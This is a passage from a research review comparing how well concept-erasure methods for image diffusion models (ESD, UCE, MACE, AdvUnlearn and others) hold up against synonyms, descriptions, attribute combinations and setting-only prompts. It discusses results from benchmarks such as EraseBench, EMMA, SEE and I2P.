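*MACE* tests synonyms in one short sentence. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) uses more varied prompts. Its benchmark, EraseBench, includes synonyms among several kinds of test, as EMMA does. A language model wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, from simple to elaborate, and each prompt produced ten images. Some of the alternative terms are narrower than the erased name, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for "cat".

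EraseBench also adds a method that edits the text encoder, AdvUnlearn. The results below are for ten objects and fifteen artists, again as shares of the original model's rate:

| Method | What it changes | Objects: name → synonyms | Artists: name → synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | Modules after cross-attention | 9% → 22% | 12% → 56% |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 18% → 42% | 28% → 45% |
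| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 10% → 43% | 20% → 46% |
| ESD | U-Net | 28% → 56% | 21% → 77% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 48% → 76% | 29% → 65% |

Every method worked less well on synonyms and paraphrases than on the name, especially for artists. ESD left 21% of the original rate when a prompt used the artist's name and 77% when it used an alternative expression.

Fine-tuning the text encoder shows no particular advantage with synonyms. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the encoder, erased the names of objects more thoroughly than MACE did, but the two methods performed almost equally on synonyms for both objects and artists. The case for editing the encoder depends on it already giving similar vectors to prompts with the same meaning. If it did, AdvUnlearn should have kept more of its lead. AdvUnlearn's training could also explain the smaller lead, since resistance to attack prompts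 may not carry over to words that people use.

Amara and colleagues suggest that Receler's strong results come from its adversarial prompts and its erasers' ability to capture textual meaning. That fits Huang and colleagues' own results with learned prompts. Receler's advantage doesn't extend to artists, where MACE and AdvUnlearn left a smaller share than Receler did.

Erasing a concept can also damage similar ones. For objects, Receler, MACE, AdvUnlearn and ESD all lowered recognition of similar things, such as tigers after the erasure of cats, from 85% to between 64% and 66%. Receler's lead on object synonyms therefore didn't come from greater damage to similar objects. UCE kept recognition at 83%, but most synonyms still produced the erased object. For artists, the damage varied more. Recognition of similar styles fell from 69% to 49% with MACE, 27% with AdvUnlearn and 23% with Receler.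 Alternative expressions for an artist still produced the erased style about equally often with MACE and AdvUnlearn, but MACE preserved similar styles far better.

Synonym scores depend heavily on the test. MACE's share was 13% on Lu, Wang and colleagues' prompts and 42% on EraseBench's objects, while UCE's rose from 28% to 76%. The two tests used different concepts and prompts. They also differed in the anchors they gave to methods that needed one. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, while Lu, Wang and colleagues used words such as "sky". A synonym score from one paper is therefore a poor guide to a method's rank in another.

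### Aliases that a language model proposes

A fixed list of synonyms can miss expressions that users would think of. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (July 2026), Xue, Chen and colleagues presented a system in which several language-model agents propose tests of an erased model, write the code to run them and learn from the results. The agents' tests combine rewording with other ways of probing the model, so their overall success rate doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

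In one baseline, a language model writes expressions that refer to the erased concept in other words, such as "Disneyland mouse mascot" for Mickey Mouse. These are aliases more than strict synonyms, and some come close to descriptions. Xue, Chen and colleagues erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, using 200 rounds of training, and then generated 100 images for each concept. They used a vision-language model to check most of the images for the concept and a nudity detector to check for explicit content.

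| Kind of concept | Images that showed the erased concept |
|---|---|
| Objects | Airplane 94%, dog 90%, bird 76% |
| Artists' styles | Van Gogh 32%, Andy Warhol 9%, Pablo Picasso 7% |
| Characters | Superman 1%, Mickey Mouse 0% |
| Explicit content | Nudity 38%, violence 28% |

For everyday objects, the erasure barely worked on other expressions. The share for airplanes would be 94% even if the original model had drawn one in every image. Both versions of ESD did considerably better on Lu, Wang and colleagues' synonyms, with airplane shares of 34% and 6%. Training length may explain some of the difference, since Gandikota and colleagues' published settings use 1,000 updates.

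The low figures for characters are much harder to interpret because Xue, Chen and colleagues don't give the original model's rates for the same expressions. "Disneyland mouse mascot" may have reliably produced Mickey Mouse before erasure, in which case the edit worked very well, or it may already have produced a generic mouse in a costume. Many ordinary objects have several common names that all produce the same picture, but a character usually has only one, and an alias may be too weak to produce the character even in an unedited model.

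## Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

An alias such as "Disneyland mouse mascot" still works partly as a name, while a full description gives the model only attributes. One test prompt from Wei and colleagues, "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", describes a dog without naming it. Editing the embedding of "dog" has no effect on such a prompt, but editing other components may. The most direct comparison of those components comes from two research groups that erased nudity with both ESD-x and ESD-u.

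### Nudity in prompts that seldom mention it

Both groups tested their models on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Safe Latent Diffusion introduced to measure how often image models produce unsafe pictures. The prompts cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Most contain no explicit terms, so an edit that reacts only to words such as "nude" would have little effect on the images they produce.

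Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity for this reason. To check this, they trained ESD-x and ESD-u on the single word "nudity" with the same erasure strength, $\eta = 3$, and generated an image for every I2P prompt. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Q16 detects inappropriate content in general and tends to flag too much.

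| Category | Original | ESD-x, η = 3 | ESD-u, η = 3 | ESD-u, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

In the sexual category, ESD-x reduced the rate from 0.35 to 0.23 (66% of the original), and ESD-u reduced it to 0.12 (34%). Gandikota and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of explicit words in the prompts.

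The other rows complicate that explanation. At $\eta = 3$, ESD-u beat ESD-x by 0.11 on sexual content, but also by 0.11 on hate, 0.13 on illegal activity and 0.14 on shocking content, though neither model was trained on those last three categories. Some images in those categories may contain nudity, which would account for part of the difference. But a model that had become worse at drawing many things would produce the same pattern, and ESD-u damages ordinary objects more at $\eta = 3$ than at $\eta = 1$.

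The weaker ESD-u model gives a fairer comparison. With a third of the erasure strength, it still beat ESD-x by 0.07 on sexual content, but its lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05 in every other category except harassment. So ESD-u seems to have a specific advantage on nudity, though a smaller one than it appears at equal strength.

This advantage may not be related to unseen wording. Gandikota and colleagues don't report how often each model generated nudity when explicitly prompted for it, and they don't separate the I2P prompts that contain explicit terms from those that don't. If ESD-x also generated twice as much nudity as ESD-u when prompted with the word "nudity", the I2P gap would only show that ESD-x is the weaker edit. This is plausible because ESD-x was weaker on plain class names in Lu, Wang and colleagues' experiment with ten object classes.

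### The same comparison by a second group

Bui and colleagues repeated the test with models they trained themselves, using the same number of training steps and the same learning rate for every method. They measured the proportion of the 4,703 images in which NudeNet found any exposed body part. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, so they reported results at several thresholds, with higher thresholds excluding more of the doubtful detections. The figures in brackets are shares of the original rate.

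| Threshold | Original | ESD-x | ESD-u | Bui and colleagues' method | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.69% | 10.25% (61%) | 5.32% (32%) | 3.64% (22%) | 6.87% (41%) |
| 0.5 | 10.91% | 5.83% (53%) | 2.36% (22%) | 1.70% (16%) | 3.42% (31%) |
| 0.7 | 5.46% | 2.17% (40%) | 0.74% (14%) | 0.40% (7%) | 0.68% (12%) |
| 0.8 | 2.02% | 0.68% (34%) | 0.23% (11%) | 0.06% (3%) | 0.21% (10%) |

At the lowest threshold, the shares for ESD-x and ESD-u (61% and 32%) are close to those from Gandikota and colleagues' sexual category (66% and 34%), even though the two research groups counted different things. The relative gap widens at stricter thresholds, with ESD-x leaving about twice as many flagged images as ESD-u at 0.3 and about three times as many at 0.7 and 0.8. The difference therefore doesn't come from borderline images that are flagged only at low thresholds.

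Bui and colleagues write that their own method also works better when it fine-tunes the non-cross-attention weights. They report figures only for that version, so ESD provides the only numerical comparison of the two sets of weights under the same objective. They also report no image-quality score for ESD-x, so it is unclear how much of ESD-u's lead comes from degraded image quality.

UCE's results make it hard to explain ESD-x's poor result by the location of the weights. UCE also edits cross-attention, yet it left far less nudity than ESD-x at every threshold. At 0.7 and 0.8 it did about as well as ESD-u, although at 0.8 each method had only about ten flagged images left. It also had a better FID than ESD-u (15.98 against 17.14). If editing cross-attention could not affect prompts that leave out the word "nudity", UCE should have failed in the same way as ESD-x. ESD-x's poor result must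 therefore be due at least partly to how ESD trains those layers.

### Nine terms instead of one

In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on I2P, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and more than a dozen methods. They trained the methods on the same nine terms, including "naked", "topless" and "buttocks", which removes one source of variation. They counted an image as nude if NudeNet found exposed breasts or genitals of either sex with a score above 0.45. The original model produced such images for 17.80% of the prompts.

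| Method | What it changes | Nude images | Share of the original rate | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 0.57% | 3% | 0.293 |
| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 0.57% | 3% | 0.277 |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder, first block | 0.66% | 4% | 0.306 |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 0.89% | 5% | 0.306 |
| HiRM-R | Text encoder, first block | 0.96% | 5% | 0.304 |
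| Concept Ablation | U-Net, version not stated | 1.06% | 6% | 0.316 |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 1.19% | 7% | 0.293 |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder, one matrix | 2.02% | 11% | 0.289 |
| ESD | U-Net, version not stated | 3.78% | 21% | 0.313 |

HiRM-R is the random-direction version of Lee and colleagues' method. For nudity, HiRM-S instead pushes the text vectors towards vectors with the nudity component subtracted. RECE extends UCE with adversarial training. The original model's CLIP score was 0.315, so RECE's large drop suggests that its low rate came partly from following prompts less well.

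ESD comes last by a wide margin, which seems to contradict the case for ESD-u. But Lee and colleagues don't say which version of ESD they used here, only that it fine-tunes the U-Net and that they ran the official code. They name ESD-x and ESD-u separately in another experiment, on objects and styles. They more likely used ESD-u here, since Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, and the 21% share is much closer to the 22% that Bui and colleagues measured for ESD-u at a threshold of 0.5 than to the 53% for ESD-x. The match could be a coincidence, though, because Lee's and Bui's groups used different training terms and counted different body parts.

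Even if the version were certain, the ranking would not isolate the effect of which component was fine-tuned, because the methods also differ in their objectives and in how strongly they edit the model. ESD changed the model's images on ordinary captions less than any other method in the table, with an FID of 3.91, against 9.77 for UCE and 6.75 for HiRM-S. A stronger ESD edit might have removed more nudity while changing those images about as much as the other methods did.

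Results also vary widely among methods that change the same component. In the text encoder, Diff-QuickFix left three times as many nude images as HiRM-S. In the U-Net, ESD left more than six times as many as SalUn. TraSCE had the lowest rate in the comparison, 0.45%. It changes no weights and instead steers the image away from the concept during generation.

The best methods differ too little to be ranked. HiRM-S produced about 31 nude images from 4,703 prompts and UCE about 42. When Lee and colleagues tried five random seeds for HiRM-R on a subset of 931 prompts, the nudity rate ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%, also a difference of about a dozen images. In another experiment, they combined HiRM-S with a U-Net that a different method had edited to erase 50 celebrities. The rate fell from 0.66% to 0.43%, even though nobody had trained that U-Net on nudity.

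Comparing these results with Bui and colleagues' is more informative than the ranking. When Bui and colleagues erased only "nudity", UCE left 31% of the original rate at a threshold of 0.5 and Concept Ablation left 85%. When Lee and colleagues erased nine terms, the shares were 5% and 6%. ESD's share hardly changed between the two tests, if Lee and colleagues used ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues' longer list of terms also didn't help ESD-u erase sexual content.

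One possible explanation is that extra training terms help edits to cross-attention much more than they help ESD-u. Each new term would extend a cross-attention edit to more of the wording users might choose, whereas ESD-u learns from similar partly denoised images whether the term is "naked" or "nudity". This explanation needs testing, because the two groups also used different detectors and possibly different anchors and settings for UCE and Concept Ablation.

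### Descriptions of everyday objects

Bui and colleagues tune the cross-attention weights to erase objects and styles, and the other weights to erase nudity. They reason that people can describe an object such as a cassette player in text in only a few ways, but can refer to nudity indirectly in many. EMMA, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues published in December 2025, tests this assumption about objects.

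EMMA covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and the seven categories of unsafe content from I2P. Wei and colleagues erased them with ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and with Forget-Me-Not in version 2.1. They then tested each model on up to five kinds of prompt:

- **Name:** the concept's ordinary name, as in "an image of cat".
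- **Prefix:** the name fused to another word, as in "cutecat", with ten prompts per concept.
- **Variant:** ten synonyms or nicknames from ChatGPT, such as "kitten". Celebrities and artists have no prompts of this kind.
- **Short:** five one-sentence descriptions from ChatGPT that avoid the name.
- **Long:** five more detailed versions of those descriptions.

They generated 30 images per prompt and used a separate classifier for each type of concept. To check that the descriptions made sense to people, they asked four native English speakers to read 94 of them and choose the intended concept from five options, two of which looked similar to it. The readers chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, and made no mistakes on objects.

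EMMA's erasing score is the percentage of images in which the classifier does not find the concept. Like other raw scores, it does not account for how often the original model draws the concept, so it needs converting to a share of the original rate. For long descriptions of objects, ESD scores 61.7 and the original model scores 23.2, so the object appeared in 38.3% of ESD's images and 76.8% of the original model's. ESD therefore drew the object at 50% of the original rate (38.3 / 76.8). For plain names, it did so at 11% (10.3 / 94.3).

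| Prompt | Original model draws the object | ESD | UCE | MACE | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 11% | 18% | 1.5% | 89% |
| Prefix | 76.1% | 12% | 17% | 3% | 96% |
| Variant | 59.1% | 30% | 34% | 16% | 101% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 46% | 31% | 33% | 105% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 103% |

The second column shows that the original model drew the object from a long description more than three-quarters of the time, and more reliably than from a synonym. Bui and colleagues' assumption about objects is therefore wrong, at least for common ones.

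MACE, ESD and UCE erased names well but descriptions much less well. MACE's share rose from 1.5% on names to 38% on descriptions, ESD's from 11% to 50%, and UCE's from 18% to 34%. Concept Ablation barely erased the names, so we can't tell from its other figures how far its erasure extends. Forget-Me-Not did no better, with shares between 100% and 104% on every kind of prompt.

Joining another word to the concept's name made almost no difference to erasure. The tokeniser may split "cutecat" into different pieces from "cat", as it does with a misspelling, but the text vectors evidently stay close enough for the edits to work.

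UCE was the worst of the three on names and the best on descriptions, and its erasure weakened no further between synonyms and long descriptions. MACE was nearly perfect on names but did worse on synonyms and worse still on long descriptions. MACE's training includes a stage that targets the name's own tokens, which UCE lacks. That stage would help greatly when the name is in the prompt and very little when it isn't, which may explain why MACE's erasure weakened so sharply.

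UCE and MACE, which work through cross-attention, were trained to erase an object using its name, but they also removed between half and two-thirds of the pictures that long descriptions of the object would otherwise have produced. These descriptions never used the name, so their text vectors must overlap substantially with those for the name.

Some of that reduction could come from broader damage to the models. Wei and colleagues checked how often each model could still draw similar objects, such as a motorcycle after the erasure of bicycles. UCE kept 91% of the original rate, MACE 84% and ESD 79%. Dividing each share for long descriptions by these figures gives 37% for UCE, 46% for MACE and 63% for ESD, so damage to similar objects doesn't account for most of the effect. In one example, several models with apples erased produced orange-coloured images without the features of the fruit when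 asked for an orange.

This correction relies on prompts that name the similar objects. Wei and colleagues didn't test detailed descriptions of objects they hadn't erased. If an edit made the model worse at following long descriptions in general, the model would fail to generate the erased object along with other described objects, and the erasure would look more thorough than it was.

The classifier adds another uncertainty. For four objects, Wei and colleagues labelled 50 images per model by hand and measured the overlap between the classifier's labels and their own. The overlap was 0.97 for the original model, where 1 is a perfect match, and between 0.65 and 0.70 for three erased models. The original model's prompts all named the object, while the erased models' prompts also included descriptions, so the harder prompts may explain part of the drop. Either way, small differences between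 methods on descriptions are weak evidence that one method works better than another.

EMMA also measures erasure time and side effects, which have less to do with wording. Erasing an object took about 14 minutes with ESD and 47 seconds with UCE. After ESD, pictures of an unspecified "person" leaned further towards pictures of men than in the original model, though the average change was small.

### Where the original model seldom succeeds

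Descriptions are much weaker prompts for the other kinds of concept. The table lists results for names, short descriptions and long descriptions, in that order.

| Concepts | Original model draws the concept | ESD share | UCE share | MACE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 67.8%, 18.6%, 10.9% | 3%, 35%, 41% | 7%, 45%, 55% | 5%, 62%, 63% |
| Brand logos | 42.7%, 20.0%, 15.8% | 23%, 74%, 68% | 15%, 69%, 73% | 24%, 66%, 66% |
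| Unsafe content | 52.9%, 24.7%, 39.4% | 37%, 69%, 74% | 71%, 88%, 85% | 35%, 85%, 88% |
| Celebrities | 89.7%, 4.0%, 7.5% | 4%, 20%, 28% | 0.3%, 8%, 4% | 3%, 53%, 32% |

Celebrities are the clearest case where the scores are not very informative, because the original model's 96.0 on short descriptions leaves only four points for any method to gain. People could identify the celebrity from the description in 93% of cases when given five names to choose from, but a model has to generate the face, and the descriptions often give little detail about it. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to mention distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact, so a description may cover someone's successful albums but not their appearance.

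These results are hard to interpret even after dividing by the original rate. After Concept Ablation, the celebrity appeared in 9.3% of images from short descriptions, up from 4.0% before, or 233% of the original rate. Erasure probably didn't make the model better at depicting people from descriptions. Wei and colleagues ran Concept Ablation with more denoising steps than the original model, which may have produced clearer faces, and the classifier also recognised more of the celebrities they hadn't erased. When the original rate is this low, a change in how researchers generate the images can affect the result more than the erasure does.

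The results for artists' styles are more useful, but the raw scores can mislead. MACE left 63% of the style on long descriptions and 5% on names, although its raw scores for the two were close (93.1 and 96.4). The description for Van Gogh mentions starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees, so it resembles the "starry night painting" prompt that still produced his style after Kumari and colleagues had erased it.

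ESD has the lowest shares for styles, but it also did the most damage to similar artists' styles. Its models could generate those styles only 29% as often as the original model, compared with 44% for UCE and 85% for MACE. The more a method damaged similar styles, the lower its share on descriptions. ESD's advantage on descriptions of styles may therefore have little to do with linking those descriptions to Van Gogh.

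Classifier mistakes also inflate the shares when the original rate is low. Suppose the style classifier wrongly labels 3% of all images as Van Gogh, before and after erasure. If it detects his style in 10.9% of the original model's images, even a perfect edit would leave a share of 3 / 10.9, or 28%. On plain names, with an original rate of 67.8%, the same mistakes would leave a share of 4%. Some of the rise from names to descriptions could come from this effect, especially for logos and styles.

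When prompts described unsafe content, ESD left the smallest share of it. UCE left 85% or more, although it had done very well on nudity in Lee and colleagues' test. These results average over categories as different as hate and illegal activity, which are much harder to capture in a few training words. The prompts were also mild. Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the long descriptions "indirect, subtle, and fully safe", and people matched the short ones to the right category only 79% of the time.

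### Which weights the five methods tuned

Wei and colleagues classify ESD, UCE and MACE as methods that remap one concept to another through cross-attention, and Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not as optimisation methods. They conclude that remapping works better. However, these categories don't separate the methods by which part of the model they change. Concept Ablation and UCE both changed the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which contain 19.2 million parameters. MACE changed the same matrices and some small additional ones.

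ESD's position is uncertain because Wei and colleagues don't say which version they used for which concepts. Their supplement describes ESD as an edit to the cross-attention layers but lists its trained parameters as "44M / 816M". The first number, about 5% of the U-Net, matches ESD-x, and the second matches ESD-u. If Wei and colleagues followed Gandikota and colleagues' advice, they used ESD-u for objects and unsafe content and ESD-x for styles. The object results don't settle the question, because ESD's share on synonyms was 30%, between the 19% for ESD-u and 38% for ESD-x in Lu, Wang and colleagues' test.

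Their account of Forget-Me-Not has a similar problem. They write that they tuned cross-attention, but the 866 million parameters they list are the size of a whole U-Net.

The conclusion from EMMA therefore depends on whether its ESD object models were ESD-u or ESD-x. If they were ESD-u, then changing weights that never read the text directly worked less well on descriptions than editing cross-attention, leaving 50% of the original rate compared with 34% for UCE and 38% for MACE. That would count against the main argument for ESD-u, which predicts its greatest advantage on these prompts. The evidence would be limited, however, because Wei and colleagues trained ESD for 200 updates instead of the published 1,000, and longer training might have extended the erasure further. If the object models were ESD-x, then all three methods that worked had changed cross-attention, and EMMA's results don't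 show whether changing another location would work better.

Results can vary widely even when methods change the same matrices. UCE and Concept Ablation did so, but on plain names UCE left 18% of the original rate and Concept Ablation left 89%. UCE and MACE also both erased objects mainly through those matrices. The share of the original rate that UCE left on long descriptions was less than twice the share it left on names, while for MACE it was about 25 times as high. The methods' objectives, anchors and training prompts must account for these differences.

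None of the five methods in EMMA edits the text encoder, so EMMA provides no evidence on whether the encoder already gives a concept's name and its description similar vectors. Lee and colleagues' nudity results come closest to testing this, and HiRM-S and UCE performed about equally well in them. Wei and colleagues have released their code and prompts. Their 79 objects would suit a controlled comparison of components because the original model can usually generate the object from its description.

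## New combinations and settings that imply the concept

Like a description, a prompt that uses an erased concept's name in a new combination can bring the concept back. An example is "small red wooden car" after a developer has erased "car". A prompt that mentions only a setting where the concept usually appears can also bring it back. "A jockey at the racetrack" neither names nor describes a horse, but Stable Diffusion will probably draw one.

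### Sixty-four prompts for each object

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests new combinations with a benchmark called SEE, which arranges concepts in a tree. The top level has 11 categories, such as "vehicle", and the next has 79 everyday objects. Each object branches into its combinations with three sizes, three colours and three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object: the name alone, nine with one attribute, 27 with two and 27 with three. Erasing "car" should remove everything below it in the tree and nothing else.

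The researchers generated four images per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures. The four checks largely agreed, and the shares below use CLIP. The tables in this section list the text encoder as AdvUnlearn's location because it is the default and the researchers don't specify another. SPM trains small adapters added to the model.

| Method | What it changes | Share for the erased object and its combinations | Share kept for other concepts |
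|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 25% | 63% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 27% | 60% |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 31% | 60% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 32% | 73% |
| ESD | U-Net, version not stated | 35% | 58% |
| SPM | Added adapters | 37% | 58% |

The fine-tuned component explains little of this ranking. The two methods with the lowest shares edit different components, one the cross-attention and the other the text encoder, but both train against adversarial inputs. RECE and UCE change the same matrices, so RECE's seven-point lead over UCE must come from its training, which also made it ten points worse on other concepts. The results for RECE, MACE, UCE and SPM changed by only about a point on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder.

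The object mattered more than the method. With MACE, the rate fell to 42% of its original value for forks and 79% for teddy bears.

In Saha and colleagues' plots, the erased object returns more often as the prompt moves further from the bare name. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". A likely reason is that the vector at "car" in "small red wooden car" also encodes the three adjectives before it, so an edit to the key and value matrices trained on the bare name has less effect. An edit to the non-cross-attention weights may also have less effect, since a half-formed image of a wooden car looks less like the cars in training. An extra word doesn't always weaken the erasure, as EMMA's fused names such as "cutecat" showed.

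### From a category to its members

Saha and colleagues also erased whole categories and then prompted for their members, such as "car" or "red car" after erasing "vehicle". Every method did badly. On average, CLIP recognised the category in 92% of the original model's images and in 81% to 84% of the edited models' images, or about 90% of the original rate. The rates were also about 90% or higher for "vehicle" and "animal", which are clearer targets than categories such as "outdoor", since a developer who erased "outdoor" might not want to lose fire hydrants.

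The vehicle result may count against ESD-u. A picture generated from the prompt "vehicle" presumably shows a particular vehicle, often a car, so training on that prompt should teach the non-cross-attention weights to respond to partly formed images of cars. But the rate for vehicles was 94.0% after ESD, compared with 95.7% in the original model. Saha and colleagues may have used ESD-x, but if they used ESD-u, the erasure did not extend through the image features as ESD-u's proponents would expect.

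Editing the text vectors during generation, without changing any weights, reduced these rates much further. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on SEE. Semantic Surgery finds words in the prompt that CLIP places close to the target and subtracts the target's direction from the text vectors, which lowered the average rate to 30%. The paper's own method, HGSS, also looks words up in WordNet, a database of word meanings that lists a poodle as a kind of mammal, and lowered the average rate to 10%.

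Most of the improvement over Semantic Surgery came from the lookup, which supplies the missing words instead of relying on the encoder to connect them. Both methods drew the concepts they were meant to keep only about 30% of the time. Dai and colleagues chose those concepts differently from Saha and colleagues, so this figure isn't comparable with the table above. But it is low enough that general damage could explain much of the reduction.

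Developers can also supply the missing wordings during erasure. Saha and colleagues erased all 63 combinations of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", either together or one after another. Erasing them one by one removed the object more thoroughly than erasing them together or erasing only the bare name. In their sample images, the models still drew couches and bear-like objects after the 63 combinations were erased together. After one-by-one erasure, no model drew a teddy bear, and only RECE and MACE drew something like a couch.

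Here the training procedure changed the result while the component and the prompts stayed the same, possibly because every prompt contains the word "couch", so each edit removes some of what the previous one left. However, the comparison covers only the erased object, and 63 successive edits could do a lot of damage to other concepts.

### Harmless combinations

When an object is erased, its attributes can transfer to another object in the image. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts that pair the erased object with another one, such as a blue couch with a potted plant. In the original model, the second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM), with AdvUnlearn at 60%. In one example, the erased bench disappeared and the attention to "wooden" moved to a bird, which the model then drew in wood.

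In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage more broadly. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 method variants and tested harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark to score whether the attributes, positions and numbers of objects in an image matched the prompt. They also took 200 prompts that produced nudity, rewrote them without it ("a naked man" became "a man"), and scored how well the new images matched the rewritten prompts. They don't group the methods by component, but the methods' designs allow a rough grouping.

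| Method | What it changes | Share of nudity left | Composition score | Match to rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 6.5% | +1% | −2% |
| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 2.5% | −5% | −12% |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 10.5% | −17% | −37% |
| Receler | Modules after cross-attention | 5% | −7% | −4% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | Non-cross-attention weights, if run as published | 7% | −7% | −3% |
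| ESD | U-Net, version not stated | 7% | −11% | −9% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0% | −37% | −64% |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 0% | −48% | −74% |

UCE, Receler, ESD, and the method from Bui and colleagues removed nudity about equally well, so their side effects are the easiest to compare. UCE, which changes only the key and value matrices, did the least damage to composition, possibly because edits to the other weights affect image features regardless of the prompt. But MACE, which edits mainly the same matrices as UCE, erased less and did much more damage.

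AdvUnlearn's results also weaken part of the case for editing the text encoder. Its FID stayed close to the original model's (18.48 versus 17.87), even though its match to the rewritten prompts fell by almost two-thirds. The earlier comparison of AdvUnlearn's two locations relied on FID, so it may have missed this kind of damage.

### A racetrack without the word "horse"

For the second case, in which only the setting appears, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, searched LAION, a large set of captioned web images, for captions that mention a target. They kept the words that most often accompany the target. For "horse", these included "jockey", "stable", "saddle", "racetrack" and "polo".

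They then tested each erased model with four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts name the target, and indirect prompts contain only the accompanying words. Neighbour prompts name similar concepts, such as a donkey or a pony, and control prompts name unrelated ones, such as a cactus. CLIP assigned each image the best label from a list of 65.

With indirect prompts, the original model drew a cat in 96% of images but a castle in only 9.5%, so the table gives the rates for ESD and AdvUnlearn as shares of the original model's rate. Wang and colleagues applied ESD to cross-attention.

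| Erased concept | Original rate, setting only | ESD: name → setting | AdvUnlearn: name → setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 96.0% | 34% → 40% | 0% → 0% |
| Bear | 85.5% | 6% → 11% | 1% → 1% |
| Horse | 75.5% | 20% → 44% | 3% → 30% |
| Dog | 27.0% | 25% → 65% | 4% → 74% |
| Castle | 9.5% | 12% → 68% | 0% → 11% |

AdvUnlearn almost eliminated all five concepts when the prompt named them. When the prompt described only a concept's usual setting, its results ranged from complete erasure of cats to very little effect on dogs, so the same method in the same component can succeed or fail depending on the concept. SalUn and EraseDiff, which fine-tune U-Net weights, still produced horses at rates of 38% and 41% when the prompt gave only the setting, close to ESD's 44%. SalUn had erased horses far more thoroughly than the other two when the prompt named them, but this helped little with prompts that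 gave only the setting.

The table compares more methods by their averages over the five targets. Its last two columns show how often each model could still draw similar and unrelated concepts, relative to the original model.

| Method | What it changes | Name | Setting | Similar concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 1% | 5% | 56% | 94% |
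| STEREO | Not stated | 0.2% | 6% | 18% | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.5% | 15% | 71% | 99% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 19% | 18% | 89% | 99% |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 6% | 22% | 58% | 90% |
| EraseDiff | U-Net | 21% | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| ESD | Cross-attention | 19% | 36% | 81% | 97% |

STEREO, which trains against learned adversarial embeddings, achieved its low recovery rate by damaging the model. After the method erased the concept of horses, the model could draw unrelated things only 27% as often as before.

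UCE's results varied widely across the five targets. Its raw recovery rate from settings had a mean of 10.5% and a standard deviation of 23.4 points, which is possible only if nearly all the recovery came from one target. For the other four, editing the key and value matrices using only the concept's name almost eliminated the concept from its usual settings. ESD also edited cross-attention but did much worse, so these differences too depend heavily on the objective.

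### What the closeness of the prompts implies

Wang and colleagues plotted CLIP's vectors for horse-related prompts in two dimensions. Prompts that described only the setting lay close to prompts that named the horse. The researchers conclude that the evidence for a horse is spread over several words rather than contained in one token. The plot only loosely supports this, because reducing the vectors to two dimensions can make distant points look close.

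We can only infer what this closeness means for each component, because nobody has compared the components on such prompts with the same objective.

The vectors for "jockey" and "saddle" are close to those for "horse", so an encoder edit that moves the "horse" vectors should move them too. Some of the erasure should therefore extend to racetrack prompts, but the edit could also damage images of a jockey standing alone. AdvUnlearn's 30% for horses suggests that the effect carries over only partly. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the model could still generate the jockey and the racetrack.

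A cross-attention edit receives the same vectors, so it should face the same trade-off. If the vectors for a jockey on foot and a jockey in a race are nearly identical, changing the key and value matrices can't easily affect one without affecting the other.

An edit to the non-cross-attention weights, as in ESD-u, needs only a partly formed horse in the image to take effect, and the original model drew a horse from the setting prompts about three-quarters of the time. In principle, the edit could remove the horse and leave a jockey walking past the stables intact. These prompts should therefore be among the best cases for ESD-u, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on them.

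### Damage to similar concepts

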